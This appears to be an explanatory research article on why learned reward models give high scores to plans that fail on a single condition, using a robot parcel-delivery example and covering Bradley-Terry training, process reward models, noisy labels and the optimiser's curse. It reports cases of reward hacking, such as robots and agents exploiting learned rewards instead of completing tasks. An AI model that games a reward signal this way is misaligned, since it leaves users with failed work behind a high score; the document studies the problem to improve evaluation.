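# Why learned reward models misjudge almost-correct plans

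## What a near-miss plan is and how a reward model comes to judge it

A planner is a program that works out a sequence of steps towards a goal. Many planners now use a language model to write a large number of candidate plans, then choose among them using scores from a second trained program, the reward model. This works as long as the high scores go to plans that would succeed. A near-miss plan is right in nearly every detail but fails because one condition on the way to the goal doesn't hold. Such a plan can score about as well as a correct one, or better, so a procedure that searches for high scores will tend to find it.

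The failure has no settled name. Researchers in different fields call parts of it false positives, reward hacking, over-optimisation or verifier exploitation.

### A parcel for a locked room

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to room 12 of an office building. The door is locked, and the key hangs in the caretaker's office next to the keys to all the other rooms. Here is a plan that works:

1. Pick up the parcel at the front desk.
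2. Carry it to the caretaker's office.
3. Take the key to room 12.
4. Go to the door of room 12.
5. Put the parcel down.
6. Turn the key in the lock.
7. Open the door.
8. Pick up the parcel.
9. Put it on the table inside.
10. Report the delivery.

If we change step 3 to "Take the key to room 13" and leave the other nine steps alone, the key doesn't turn at step 6 and the parcel stays in the corridor.

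A *plan* is a sequence of steps proposed to reach a goal, and people or programs can judge it before or after the robot carries it out. Here the final goal is for the parcel to be in room 12. The plan must first meet an intermediate condition, "the door is unlocked", which is its *mid-level goal* (much of the planning literature says "subgoal"). The version with the wrong key is a *near-miss plan* because it resembles a successful plan in almost every respect but fails to meet a condition that the goal requires.

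A *reward model* is a trained model that scores a plan, step or outcome, and the score is meant to predict human preference or correctness. A good score for the wrong-key plan is a *false positive*. If a researcher puts the plan in a training set or test as an example of failure, and chooses it because it is hard to tell from a correct plan, it is a *hard negative*. An *exact check* tests for success without relying on a learned score, for example by running the plan in a simulator and checking whether the door opens.

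Patrick Winston used "near miss" decades ago for examples that only just fall outside a concept, but current authors use the phrase loosely. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark from pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. They made some of their near-misses by slightly editing the agent's text in a top-scoring trajectory, leaving the recorded tool calls and results unchanged. In their planning tasks, the near-miss negatives are mostly redundant calls and missed chances to reuse a result. The parcel equivalent is a robot that walks to the caretaker's office twice but still delivers the parcel. The benchmark's rule-based edits, some of which swap one entity for another or drop a constraint, are closer to the wrong key. Interpreting a result about "near-misses" therefore requires knowing which sort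 the test contained.

### Plans that fail for other reasons

A plan that stops after step 5 hasn't delivered anything either, but nothing in it is wrong, and it would succeed with five more steps. A search that builds plans piece by piece routinely handles unfinished plans, and a reward model should score the good ones highly. The wrong-key plan needs more than an ending, because someone has to go back for the other key.

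Often the robot can do just that. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then uses the back button, and argues that actions in agent tasks therefore have no clear-cut correctness. The definition of a near-miss applies to the plan as written, without repairs. How much damage a near-miss does depends on the setting. If the caretaker goes home at five, or the key snaps off in the lock, the robot is at a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

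Repair also complicates the labels that a reward model learns from. Xi and colleagues describe a common automatic method that runs several continuations from a step and marks the step as good if any of them reaches the goal. They used 16 continuations per step when they compared this method with their own. If those continuations let the robot walk back to the caretaker, taking the wrong key can get the same label as taking the right one. The label is then correct about what the robot could still achieve but wrong about the ten-step plan.

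A reward model can also go wrong on inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a plan to lower the parcel through the window from the roof. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, seem to have run into this problem in mathematics. They trained a reward model on a public set of human-labelled solutions and found that even simple selection by score exploited it easily. They guessed that the cause was a mismatch between the solutions in the dataset, which GPT-4 had written, and those in their own experiments, which used PaLM 2. The wrong-key plan poses almost the opposite problem, because it looks exactly like the plans the reward model has learned to score highly.

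### How comparisons become a score

The usual way to train a reward model starts with pairs. People, or another model, look at two candidates for the same task and pick the better one. The training procedure then looks for scores that would explain the choices, under a statistical model of preference called Bradley-Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are the two candidates, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a judge picks A. The reward model r gives each candidate a score, r(A) or r(B), which is a single number that can be positive or negative. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 points for A gives about 0.88, and a lead of 0.1 gives about 0.52.

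Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this form from an older one in which each item has a hidden positive strength and its chance of winning is proportional to that strength. Writing the strength as e raised to the score gives the formula above. Training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. If the right-key plan is the chosen one, the loss is about 0.13 when it scores 2 points higher than the other plan and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the correct order. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts the internal state at the last word into one number. That number has to reflect all ten steps, including the one with the room number.

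The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. A score of 7 for the wrong-key plan is high or low only relative to the right-key plan's score. For this reason, reward models are often evaluated by *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better item higher.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, the choice of training pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, and pairs that are too similar may bring noisy and expensive labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that with enough comparisons the learned score converges to the true reward up to an added constant, and it favours pairs that are fairly close in reward. These two pieces of advice use different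 notions of closeness, and the parcel pair is close in only one sense, since its plans differ by a single number in wording but as much as possible in result. A labeller who reads carefully and knows which key opens which door will find the choice easy, but one who skims will miss the difference.

Missing knowledge of that kind also affects how items are ranked. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when preferences depend on context the learner doesn't observe and pairs are drawn uniformly, the best-fitting scores rank items by their average chance of winning a comparison. This ranking can differ from a ranking by expected usefulness, which is what a planner wants.

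### Scoring the outcome or scoring the steps

An *outcome reward model* scores a finished solution as a whole. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, the model trains on single solutions labeled as successes or failures, without needing pairs, and learns to predict the probability of success. Some authors also use the term for a model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, though Lambert classes that as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Either type gives the parcel plan a single number, so a score that is too high doesn't show that the error is in step 3.

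A *process reward model* scores each step. It returns ten scores for the parcel plan, and a good model would give step 3 a low score. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, is based on the view that long tasks need step-by-step scoring because a judgment at the end is often too sparse a signal to guide the earlier decisions.

To compare whole plans, a planner has to combine the step scores, and the method affects how clearly it separates a near-miss from a correct plan. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.95 to every sound step and 0.3 to taking the wrong key. The mean is 0.885 for the wrong-key plan and 0.95 for the right one, a gap small enough that noise could reverse it. The gap is wider with the minimum (0.3 against 0.95) or the product (about 0.19 against 0.60). Snell and colleagues used only the last step's score, which did best in their tests on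 mathematics, and Xi and colleagues did the same for agents. In the parcel example, this works only if the score for "Report the delivery" still reflects which key the robot picked up seven steps earlier.

Researchers also disagree about what a step score should measure. Early work in mathematics scored whether the step was correct. Xi and colleagues instead score how likely the agent is to reach the goal after the step (promise) and how much the step changed that likelihood (progress). They tested this on three tasks, including a grid world with keys and locked doors. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, use a small example to show why the change in likelihood matters. In it, one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and another has a 30% chance. A next step lowers the first to 55%, while a different step raises the second to 50%. A search that uses only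 the resulting chance ranks the 55% solution higher, even though the step that led to it made success less likely.

A progress measure counts walking to the caretaker's office as a good step, even though it leads away from room 12. It should count taking the wrong key as a bad step. But the measure depends on an estimate of future success, so if the model doesn't detect that the key is wrong, it will score both promise and progress too high. Work on these models is also newer in planning than in mathematics, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) still lists integrating them with agent planning as an open challenge.

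### How a score steers a search

*Search* is any procedure that generates candidates and uses scores to choose which to extend or keep. The simplest is *best-of-N selection*: generate N complete plans and keep the one with the highest score. Setlur and colleagues note that, with a flawless scorer, if a single attempt succeeds with probability p, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A planner that gets one plan in ten right would therefore succeed about 81% of the time with 16 tries. The formula assumes that the scorer never places a wrong-key plan above a right one.

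Snell and colleagues used a variant for mathematics that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so that one overrated solution counts for less. Plans usually have no short answer to group them by, so this safeguard doesn't directly apply to them.

*Beam search* applies the score earlier. The planner writes several candidates for the first step, scores them, keeps the best few, extends each of those in several ways, and repeats. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search keeps 4 partial solutions and extends each in up to 12 ways, so each round produces up to 48 candidates and discards up to 44. In the parcel task, the third round is the dangerous one. If all four remaining plans hold the key to room 13, the plan with the right key has been discarded, and accurate scoring at step 6 can't recover it unless the planner adds a return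 trip.

*Tree search* covers methods that keep a branching record of partial plans and decide which branch to explore next. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes one version, diverse verifier tree search, which splits the budget among separate subtrees and runs a beam search in each, so that one overrated beginning cannot crowd out all the others. Another version, lookahead search, continues the plan for a few more steps before scoring a step, and uses the score at the end of that continuation. Snell and colleagues treat it as a special case of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. Three steps of lookahead from step 3 reach the moment when the key turns. Whether that helps depends on where the continuation comes from. A simulator would leave the door shut, but a language model that merely writes the next lines may well write that it opens.

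Some planners choose among mid-level goals and leave the small steps for later. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) lists the parts of such a hierarchical planner. A generator proposes subgoals, a low-level policy finds the actions that connect them, and a planning algorithm decides which subgoal to expand next, guided by a value function that estimates the distance to the final goal. The value function plays the reward model's role here, and its mistakes matter in the same way. *Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning* (2020) warns that a planner will probably exploit overly optimistic values and produce "delusional" plans. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) also discusses searches misled by values that are wrongly high.

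There is also evidence that planning with subgoals can protect a search from bad value estimates. When Zawalski and colleagues added random noise to the value function, the success rate of ordinary step-by-step search fell sharply, in some cases to zero, but it barely fell for one of the subgoal methods. Planning in longer steps leaves fewer places where a bad estimate can mislead the search. But a reward model that overlooks room numbers makes the same mistake on every wrong-key plan, and the experiment didn't test that kind of consistent error. Distance is also hard to estimate near a locked door, since a robot outside room 12 with the wrong key is a metre from its goal but still has most of the work to do. *DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) replaces distance estimates with yes-or-no checks of whether the agent can reach a subgoal. That suits the parcel case better, provided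 the check correctly accounts for which key the robot has.

### Two questions for the evidence

Tests of scoring alone can show whether reward models score near-miss plans too high. Researchers show the model a right-key plan and a wrong-key plan, repeat this many times across many tasks, and count how often the wrong-key plan wins or passes.

A reward model that occasionally prefers a plan with the wrong key may do little harm if the planner seldom writes such plans, or if it picks from only four candidates. With a thousand candidates, the same reward model could fail badly, because the highest of many imperfect scores tends to belong to an overrated plan. Decision theorists call this effect the optimiser's curse. To find out whether search makes these errors matter, researchers have to run the search and check the selected plan with an exact test, because pairwise accuracy doesn't measure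 this.

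## Theory: why training leaves near-misses with high scores

Pairwise training teaches a reward model only how plans compare, so a wrong-key plan can still score high even when the loss fell as expected and the test results look fine. This could happen in at least four ways. The evidence for them is uneven, and all of them could affect a single reward model at once.

### Adding up the good steps

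Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 for each correct step of the parcel plan and nothing for an incorrect one. The valid plan scores 5.0. The near-miss has nine correct steps out of ten and scores 4.5, while a plan that stops after step 5 scores 2.5. Neither of these last two plans delivers the parcel as written, but by the Bradley-Terry formula, the valid plan beats the half-finished one with probability 0.92 and the near-miss with probability only 0.62.

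A judge who knows the building would choose the valid plan over the near-miss almost every time. For a reward model to express a 99% preference, its scores for the two plans would have to be about 4.6 points apart. If every step earned the same credit, the valid plan would then lead the half-finished one by 23 points. A less rigid reward model could deduct several points for the wrong key. This explanation therefore predicts misjudgments only where the model credits each step more or less on its own, without regard to what the later steps need from it.

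These scores put the three plans in the right order, so a reward model that always produced exactly these numbers would pass any pairwise test. But real scores contain errors, and a small error can reverse a gap of 0.5. Suppose that, with these errors, the model still ranks pairs as accurately as the formula's probabilities suggest, which is 92.4% for a valid plan against a half-finished one and 62.2% for a valid plan against a near-miss. On a test with 950 half-finished pairs and 50 near-miss pairs, it would rank about 878 and 31 of them correctly, for an overall accuracy of 91%. If it got every near-miss pair wrong, its accuracy would still be 88%.

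An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know which pairs it was measured on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of output pairs, and warns that benchmark figures may mislead when the reward model has to score different kinds of outputs in use. For example, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with how well a language model performed after training on the reward model's scores. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts was a much better guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, and similarly accurate reward models led to different results. Neither of the last two papers traces the mismatch to near-misses in particular.

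Reward models in games and robotics are usually designed to add up the rewards for individual steps. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trains game-playing agents from comparisons of short clips, and its formula for predicting which clip is preferred uses the sum of the rewards over each clip's 25 steps. A language model that reads a whole plan and returns one number has no such sum built in. It may learn something close to one, but that is a conjecture.

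A sum also lets good steps offset a bad one. If we add two harmless steps to the wrong-key plan, such as checking the label and closing the caretaker's door, it scores 5.5, more than the valid plan. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem in using a process reward model to train language models on mathematics. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In one nine-step example, with three steps of thinking followed by six of solution, the reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. Summing the rewards still made the thinking steps more likely, and the language model learned to think without solving anything. Training with the sum collapsed at the beginning. Replacing the sum with the lowest reward still to come gave results comparable to those of training on checked answers, in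 only about 30% as many training steps.

That experiment shows that adding up accurate step scores can give a misleading total, but the outputs it favoured were too far from being solutions to count as near-misses. Using the minimum step score instead only partly fixes the parcel example. The lowest step score is 0.5 for the valid plan and 0 for the near-miss, so the gap is the same as before. Extra harmless steps can no longer close that gap, but the half-finished plan now ties with the valid one.

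Some evidence suggests that learned rewards can handle small gaps. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards for robot tasks from camera images, breaks down its accuracy on pairs by the gap in true reward and reports more than 80% for gaps between 0.06 and 0.7. But those pairs are close in how well the robot is doing, while the two parcel plans are close only in wording, so the finding is mildly reassuring at best.

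### Rare comparisons and convenient features

Training pairs usually come from whatever the planner or agent produces. Ibarz and colleagues drew their clips uniformly at random from the agent's play because choosing clips by the reward model's uncertainty had not worked better. Suppose a planner's output is 10% valid plans, 10% near-misses and 80% worse failures, and we pair plans at random. About 2% of the pairs compare a near-miss with a valid plan, while 16% compare a near-miss with a worse failure. The near-miss therefore wins eight of these comparisons for every one it loses, and each win raises its score.

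The few useful pairs may also have poor labels, since a labeller who skims will miss the room number. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives its sharper bounds under a margin condition, roughly that the preferences in the data are clear. If the labels on near-miss pairs are close to random, such bounds offer little help with those pairs.

Even a near-miss pair with the right label may teach the model little. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out how far a single pair moves a reward model's parameters. For the final scoring layer, the size of the update is

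|sigmoid(d) − 1| × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

Here d is the chosen plan's score minus the rejected plan's score, and h is the internal state from which the scoring layer computes a score. The first factor measures how wrong the current ranking is. The second factor is the distance between the two plans' internal states, which tends to be small when the texts are nearly identical. Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network.

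Suppose the model misranks the parcel pair by 1 point and the pair's two internal states are 1 apart. The update has size 0.73. Another pair's states are 10 apart, and its update is larger, at 1.19, even though the model already ranks that pair correctly by 2 points.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect on RewardBench, an older public benchmark. Its reasoning category contains many pairs that differ by a single decisive error, and these had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. They then changed the training loss to give closer pairs more weight. With two small language models and two datasets, accuracy on the reasoning category rose by between 3 and 8 points, and the pairs that only the new version ranked correctly were mostly close ones. This is fairly direct evidence, because the data and the architecture stayed the same. But weak updates can't be the whole explanation, because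 one of the retrained models improved only from 29.5% to 32.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test of fine distinctions.

If a reward model gets little training in detecting the key, it can still do well by using features that merely accompany success. In plans written by a language model, these might be length, familiar steps or fluent wording. Researchers have measured the effect of fluency in process reward models. This problem is usually called causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

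Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, labelled using a known true reward, and tested it on pairs from separate runs. They then trained one robot controller to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

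| Task | Pairwise accuracy on test pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the bad controllers higher scores than the good ones, so weak optimisation doesn't explain the failures. In Reacher, the bad controller earned 45.0 points of learned reward and the good one 3.4. The bad controller folded the arm and spun it very fast, because speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data. In the feeding task, most training runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so it gave higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

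In the spinning-arm case, the optimisation had pushed the robot into states that the training data hardly covered. That is a different problem from misjudging a near-miss, which looks like a familiar plan. Two further experiments in the same study are closer to the parcel example. In one, Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the reward model's input. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A controller trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so only the reward model needed it. A reward model with no information about which key opens room 12 has much the same problem.

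In the other experiment, a robot had to scratch an itch. A proper scratch requires contact near the itch, at a different point from the last contact, with limited force. The reward model had all the necessary measurements, but more data, a larger network and cleaner inputs didn't produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. Many mid-level goals similarly depend on a combination of conditions. For example, you can't predict whether a door will open from the key or the lock alone, because it depends on whether they match.

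Validation accuracy also did not reliably predict behaviour in the study. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. However, the study's networks were small and took short lists of measurements as input instead of text. A large language model starts with far more knowledge about keys and doors, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language-model planners even if the mechanism does.

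### Labels that measure promise

Training a process reward model requires a label for every step, and human labels are expensive. The common substitute is Monte Carlo estimation, which runs several continuations from each step. A *hard label* marks the step as correct if any continuation succeeds, and a *soft label* is the share that succeed.

In an example with eight continuations from step 3 of the parcel plan, seven deliver the parcel if the robot has the right key, so the soft label is 0.875. If it has the wrong key, three still succeed because the robot goes back to the caretaker, so the soft label is 0.375. The hard label is "correct" in both cases. If each continuation has a one-in-five chance of recovering from a wrong step, that step gets the hard label "correct" 83% of the time (1 − 0.8^8). A sound step can also get a bad label. If the task is so difficult that only one continuation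 in ten succeeds, all eight will fail 43% of the time. *SCAN*, a study of noise in such labels, found that the models that produce them both overestimate and underestimate the correctness of steps.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested what this does to the trained model. They had first built a large Monte Carlo dataset for their own reward model, as part of Alibaba's Qwen team, and found the results disappointing. They then compared three sources of labels using two tests. In ProcessBench, the model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if the model both locates errors and recognizes correct solutions. The second test was best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven sets of problems.

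| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (the PRM800K dataset) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the judge is the cleanest because both used the same solutions. The human labels came from a different dataset, so the size of their advantage is harder to interpret, though training on them gave better results with less than a third of the data. On the hardest problem set, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels located the error in 12.1% of faulty solutions, compared with 29.8% for the model trained on human labels.

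In best-of-8 selection the order reverses, although the differences are about a point and none of the three models beat a simple majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that best-of-8 in mathematics checks only the final answer, which language models often get right despite a wrong step. The test therefore doesn't penalize a reward model for missing the wrong step, but it may penalize one that notices the step and rejects a solution that counts as correct.

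One test of this used 521 solutions with right answers but wrong steps. A model trained on a public Monte Carlo dataset located the error in an average of 3.8% of cases across the four problem sets, while the same base model trained on human labels located it in 38.2%. These solutions are almost the reverse of a near-miss plan, since they succeed despite a bad step. But the results show that Monte Carlo labels can teach a reward model to ignore bad steps, which would let a wrong-key plan score too high.

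Zhang and colleagues tried making the labels stricter by raising the number of continuations that had to succeed, from at least two of the eight to all eight. Both test results got worse as the requirement rose. Stricter rules mark more sound steps as wrong on hard problems, which seems to have done more harm than the leniency did. They got better results by keeping only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on the position of the error. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

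The labels also affect how a planner should combine step scores. A Monte Carlo score estimates future success, so the last one already reflects the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked best for models trained this way, while the product or the minimum worked better with labels from people or the judge. Using the last score may therefore help with the parcel plan. Few continuations recover after the robot has reported a delivery that never happened, so the label on step 10 should be low even if the label on step 3 was too high.

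Lenient labels matter less if the robot can replan. A score for how promising a plan is would then be close to what the planner needs, so there is a case for giving almost-correct plans partial credit.

### Treating a means as an end

People often prefer one partial plan to another because of where it is heading. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the example of a robot in a grid where only a treasure in one corner carries any reward. People prefer a path that moves towards the treasure to one that doesn't, even when both stop short of it and so earn no reward. A learner that assumes people judge paths by their total reward can explain this preference only by assigning reward to the squares near the treasure.

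The learner has then confused reward, which is what a person wants for its own sake, with value, which is the reward a person expects to follow from a situation. An unlocked door has high value to someone with a parcel to deliver and no reward of its own. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define the degree of confusion as a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from a change of scale and a constant, the learned reward equals

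(1 − β) × reward + β × value

They show how much damage a small β can do in a world with three states. The first is a common state with zero reward. At each step, an agent trying to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate goal. There the agent receives a reward of −1 per step and can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the final goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state.

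Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the final goal, so it averages 99 points per 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except at the intermediate goal, where it gives 5 points instead of −1. Under the learned reward, always moving on earns 1.03 per step and staying at the intermediate goal earns 5, so the agent that maximises the learned reward stays there for good. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed β above 0, once M is large enough and ε small enough.

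They also prove that ordinary reward learning can produce the confusion. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and consider the value of the state each move leads to, but the learning algorithm treats their choices as based on rewards alone. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state world with ε at 0.01, the final goal then needs to be worth only slightly more than 1 point for the agent to get stuck.

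According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often return to the states with high reward but can often visit some state with high value and poor reward. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. They report that an agent trained by Ibarz and colleagues on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. There is little support beyond such examples. The theorem about small β covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real settings.

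The danger for a planner depends on how the reward model scores plans and how long they may be. Suppose the model gives 1 point for every step after which the door of room 12 is unlocked, and 5 points for the delivery. The valid plan earns 10 points, 5 for the door and 5 for the delivery, and then ends. If plans may run to 20 steps, a plan that turns the right key at step 6 and then waits earns 15 points without making the delivery. This is much less of a problem when the reward model scores each plan once, as a whole.

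Unlike the waiting plan, the wrong-key plan doesn't unlock the door, so it gets this credit only if the reward model also treats the words "Turn the key in the lock" as evidence that the door is unlocked. Marklund and colleagues make a similar distinction in the game Private Eye, where the agent sometimes jumped towards a suspect at a window and missed. This suggested to them that the learned reward function rewarded almost catching him, which they call a separate phenomenon from confusing reward with value. The two errors can still add up, because a plan that only appears to unlock the door gains more when an unlocked door gets more credit.

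Theory offers ways to reward intermediate steps safely. Van Roy describes a model of human choice that scores a partial path by its summed rewards plus the value of its final state, which allows reward and value to be learned separately. Marklund and colleagues also cite a result that the best behaviour stays the best if the learned reward is the exact *advantage* of each action, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available. But agents did poorly in experiments with approximate advantages. Rewarding progress is also appealing, because an agent waiting beside an open door would earn nothing, but this too requires an accurate estimate of future success.

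## Theory: why search picks out plans that are scored too high

A reward model whose errors average out to zero can still mislead a planner, because the planner keeps the plan with the highest score. That plan may be good, or it may just be one that the model happened to score too high.

### The highest of many noisy scores

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of each option and picks the option with the highest estimate. They showed that if the analyst doesn't adjust the estimates first, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

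Take three plans that are all worth exactly 0. Each gets a score equal to its worth plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any single score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, all of it error. The excess grows with the number of candidates:

| Number of equally good candidates | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
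| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The excess shrinks as the candidates' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) give corrected figures for three options. When the true values are 1 standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At 3 standard deviations, the excess is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. Their original paper put the excess at 0.22 for 1 standard deviation because of a simulation error, so the excess shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

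For a planner, the important difference is between the reward model's average score for valid plans and its average score for near-misses. This difference can be small, as in the earlier example where every correct step gets equal credit.

The usual remedy is to discount high scores. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The simplest form of this method pulls every estimate towards the group average. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, it halves each score's distance from the average. This makes the winning plan's score more realistic, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner may well choose the same plan as before. The choice changes only if the adjustment accounts for some scores being noisier than others, for instance because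 the model is unreliable on plans involving keys.

We also can't tell from the curse whether the winning plan is a near-miss. Suppose that out of 100 candidates, 1 is valid, 10 are near-misses and the other 89 score too low to matter. Suppose also that the valid plan scores, on average, one standard deviation of the scoring error higher than a near-miss. It then beats any given near-miss 76% of the time, but to win the search it has to beat all ten, which happens only 32% of the time.

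With 1,000 candidates in the same proportions, the winner is valid 51% of the time. More search helps here, even though the winning score is more inflated. When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a 1-point lead matters more at the top of the ranking than in the middle.

Other kinds of error give different results. If the reward model ignores room numbers, near-misses score as well as valid plans on average, and the top-scoring plan is valid 1 time in 11 however many candidates there are. Suppose instead that 1 near-miss in 1,000 contains a phrase the model overrates enough to make that plan outscore every other. A search through 100 candidates, 10 of them near-misses, has about a 1% chance of including such a plan, and a search through 10,000, with 1,000 near-misses, has a 63% chance. More search then makes the choice worse, and researchers have measured such declines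 in real systems.

### Few valid plans among many near-misses

A planner can accept every plan that scores above a threshold, instead of keeping only the top one. Suppose 1% of the candidates are valid, 10% are near-misses and the rest are worse failures. Suppose also that 95% of the valid plans, 20% of the near-misses and none of the worse failures pass. Out of 10,000 candidates, the planner accepts 95 valid plans and 200 near-misses. Only 32% of the accepted plans are valid, even though the reward model classified about 98% of the candidates correctly.

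The odds that an accepted plan is valid are

(valid plans ÷ near-misses) × (acceptance rate for valid plans ÷ acceptance rate for near-misses)

In the example this is 0.1 × 4.75 = 0.475, or a 32% share. Worse failures don't appear in the formula because the model already rejects them all. A planner that makes fewer gross mistakes therefore doesn't improve this figure unless it also writes more valid plans for each near-miss.

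| Valid plans among the candidates | Near-misses that the model accepts | Valid plans among the accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 32% |

Accepting every valid plan, instead of 95% of them, would raise the 32% only to 33%. Cutting the acceptance of near-misses from 20% to 5% would double the 32%, which is the main theoretical reason to train reward models on hard negatives. The table also shows that on a harder task, where valid plans are ten times rarer but near-misses are just as common, the model can accept only 2% of near-misses, instead of 20%, if it is to stay at 32%.

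The harm from false positives depends on what happens to the accepted plans. If a simulator can check them, having 32% of them valid is quite good, because the planner needs about 3 simulator runs to find each valid plan, compared with 100 without a reward model. Even at 4.5%, it needs about 22 runs instead of 1,000. But if the robot carries out a randomly chosen accepted plan without checking it, it fails about two times out of three at 32% and more than nine times out of ten at 4.5%.

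### Ten mid-level goals in a row

Near-misses tend to become more common relative to valid plans as plans get longer. Suppose a plan has ten mid-level goals, and the reward model gives all of them high scores, but each is truly met with an independent probability of 0.9. The chance that all ten are met is 0.9^10, or 35%, while the chance that exactly one is unmet is 39%. So a near-miss is the most likely result, and about 60% of the failing plans fail on a single goal.

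For the whole plan to succeed 90% of the time, each goal would need a probability of about 99%. The robot can reach those rates if it notices each failure and gets one more try with the same odds, but it can't try again after reaching a dead end.

Independence is a strong assumption, although the same product applies if 0.9 is the probability of meeting each goal given that the robot has met all the earlier ones. If 0.9 is only the overall probability for each goal, the chance of meeting all ten could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It would be 90% if the only cause of failure were one misunderstanding, say about how the caretaker numbers the keys, that ruined all ten goals at once. The 35% is therefore an illustration, and estimating the chance for a real planner would require measuring how often its failures occur together.

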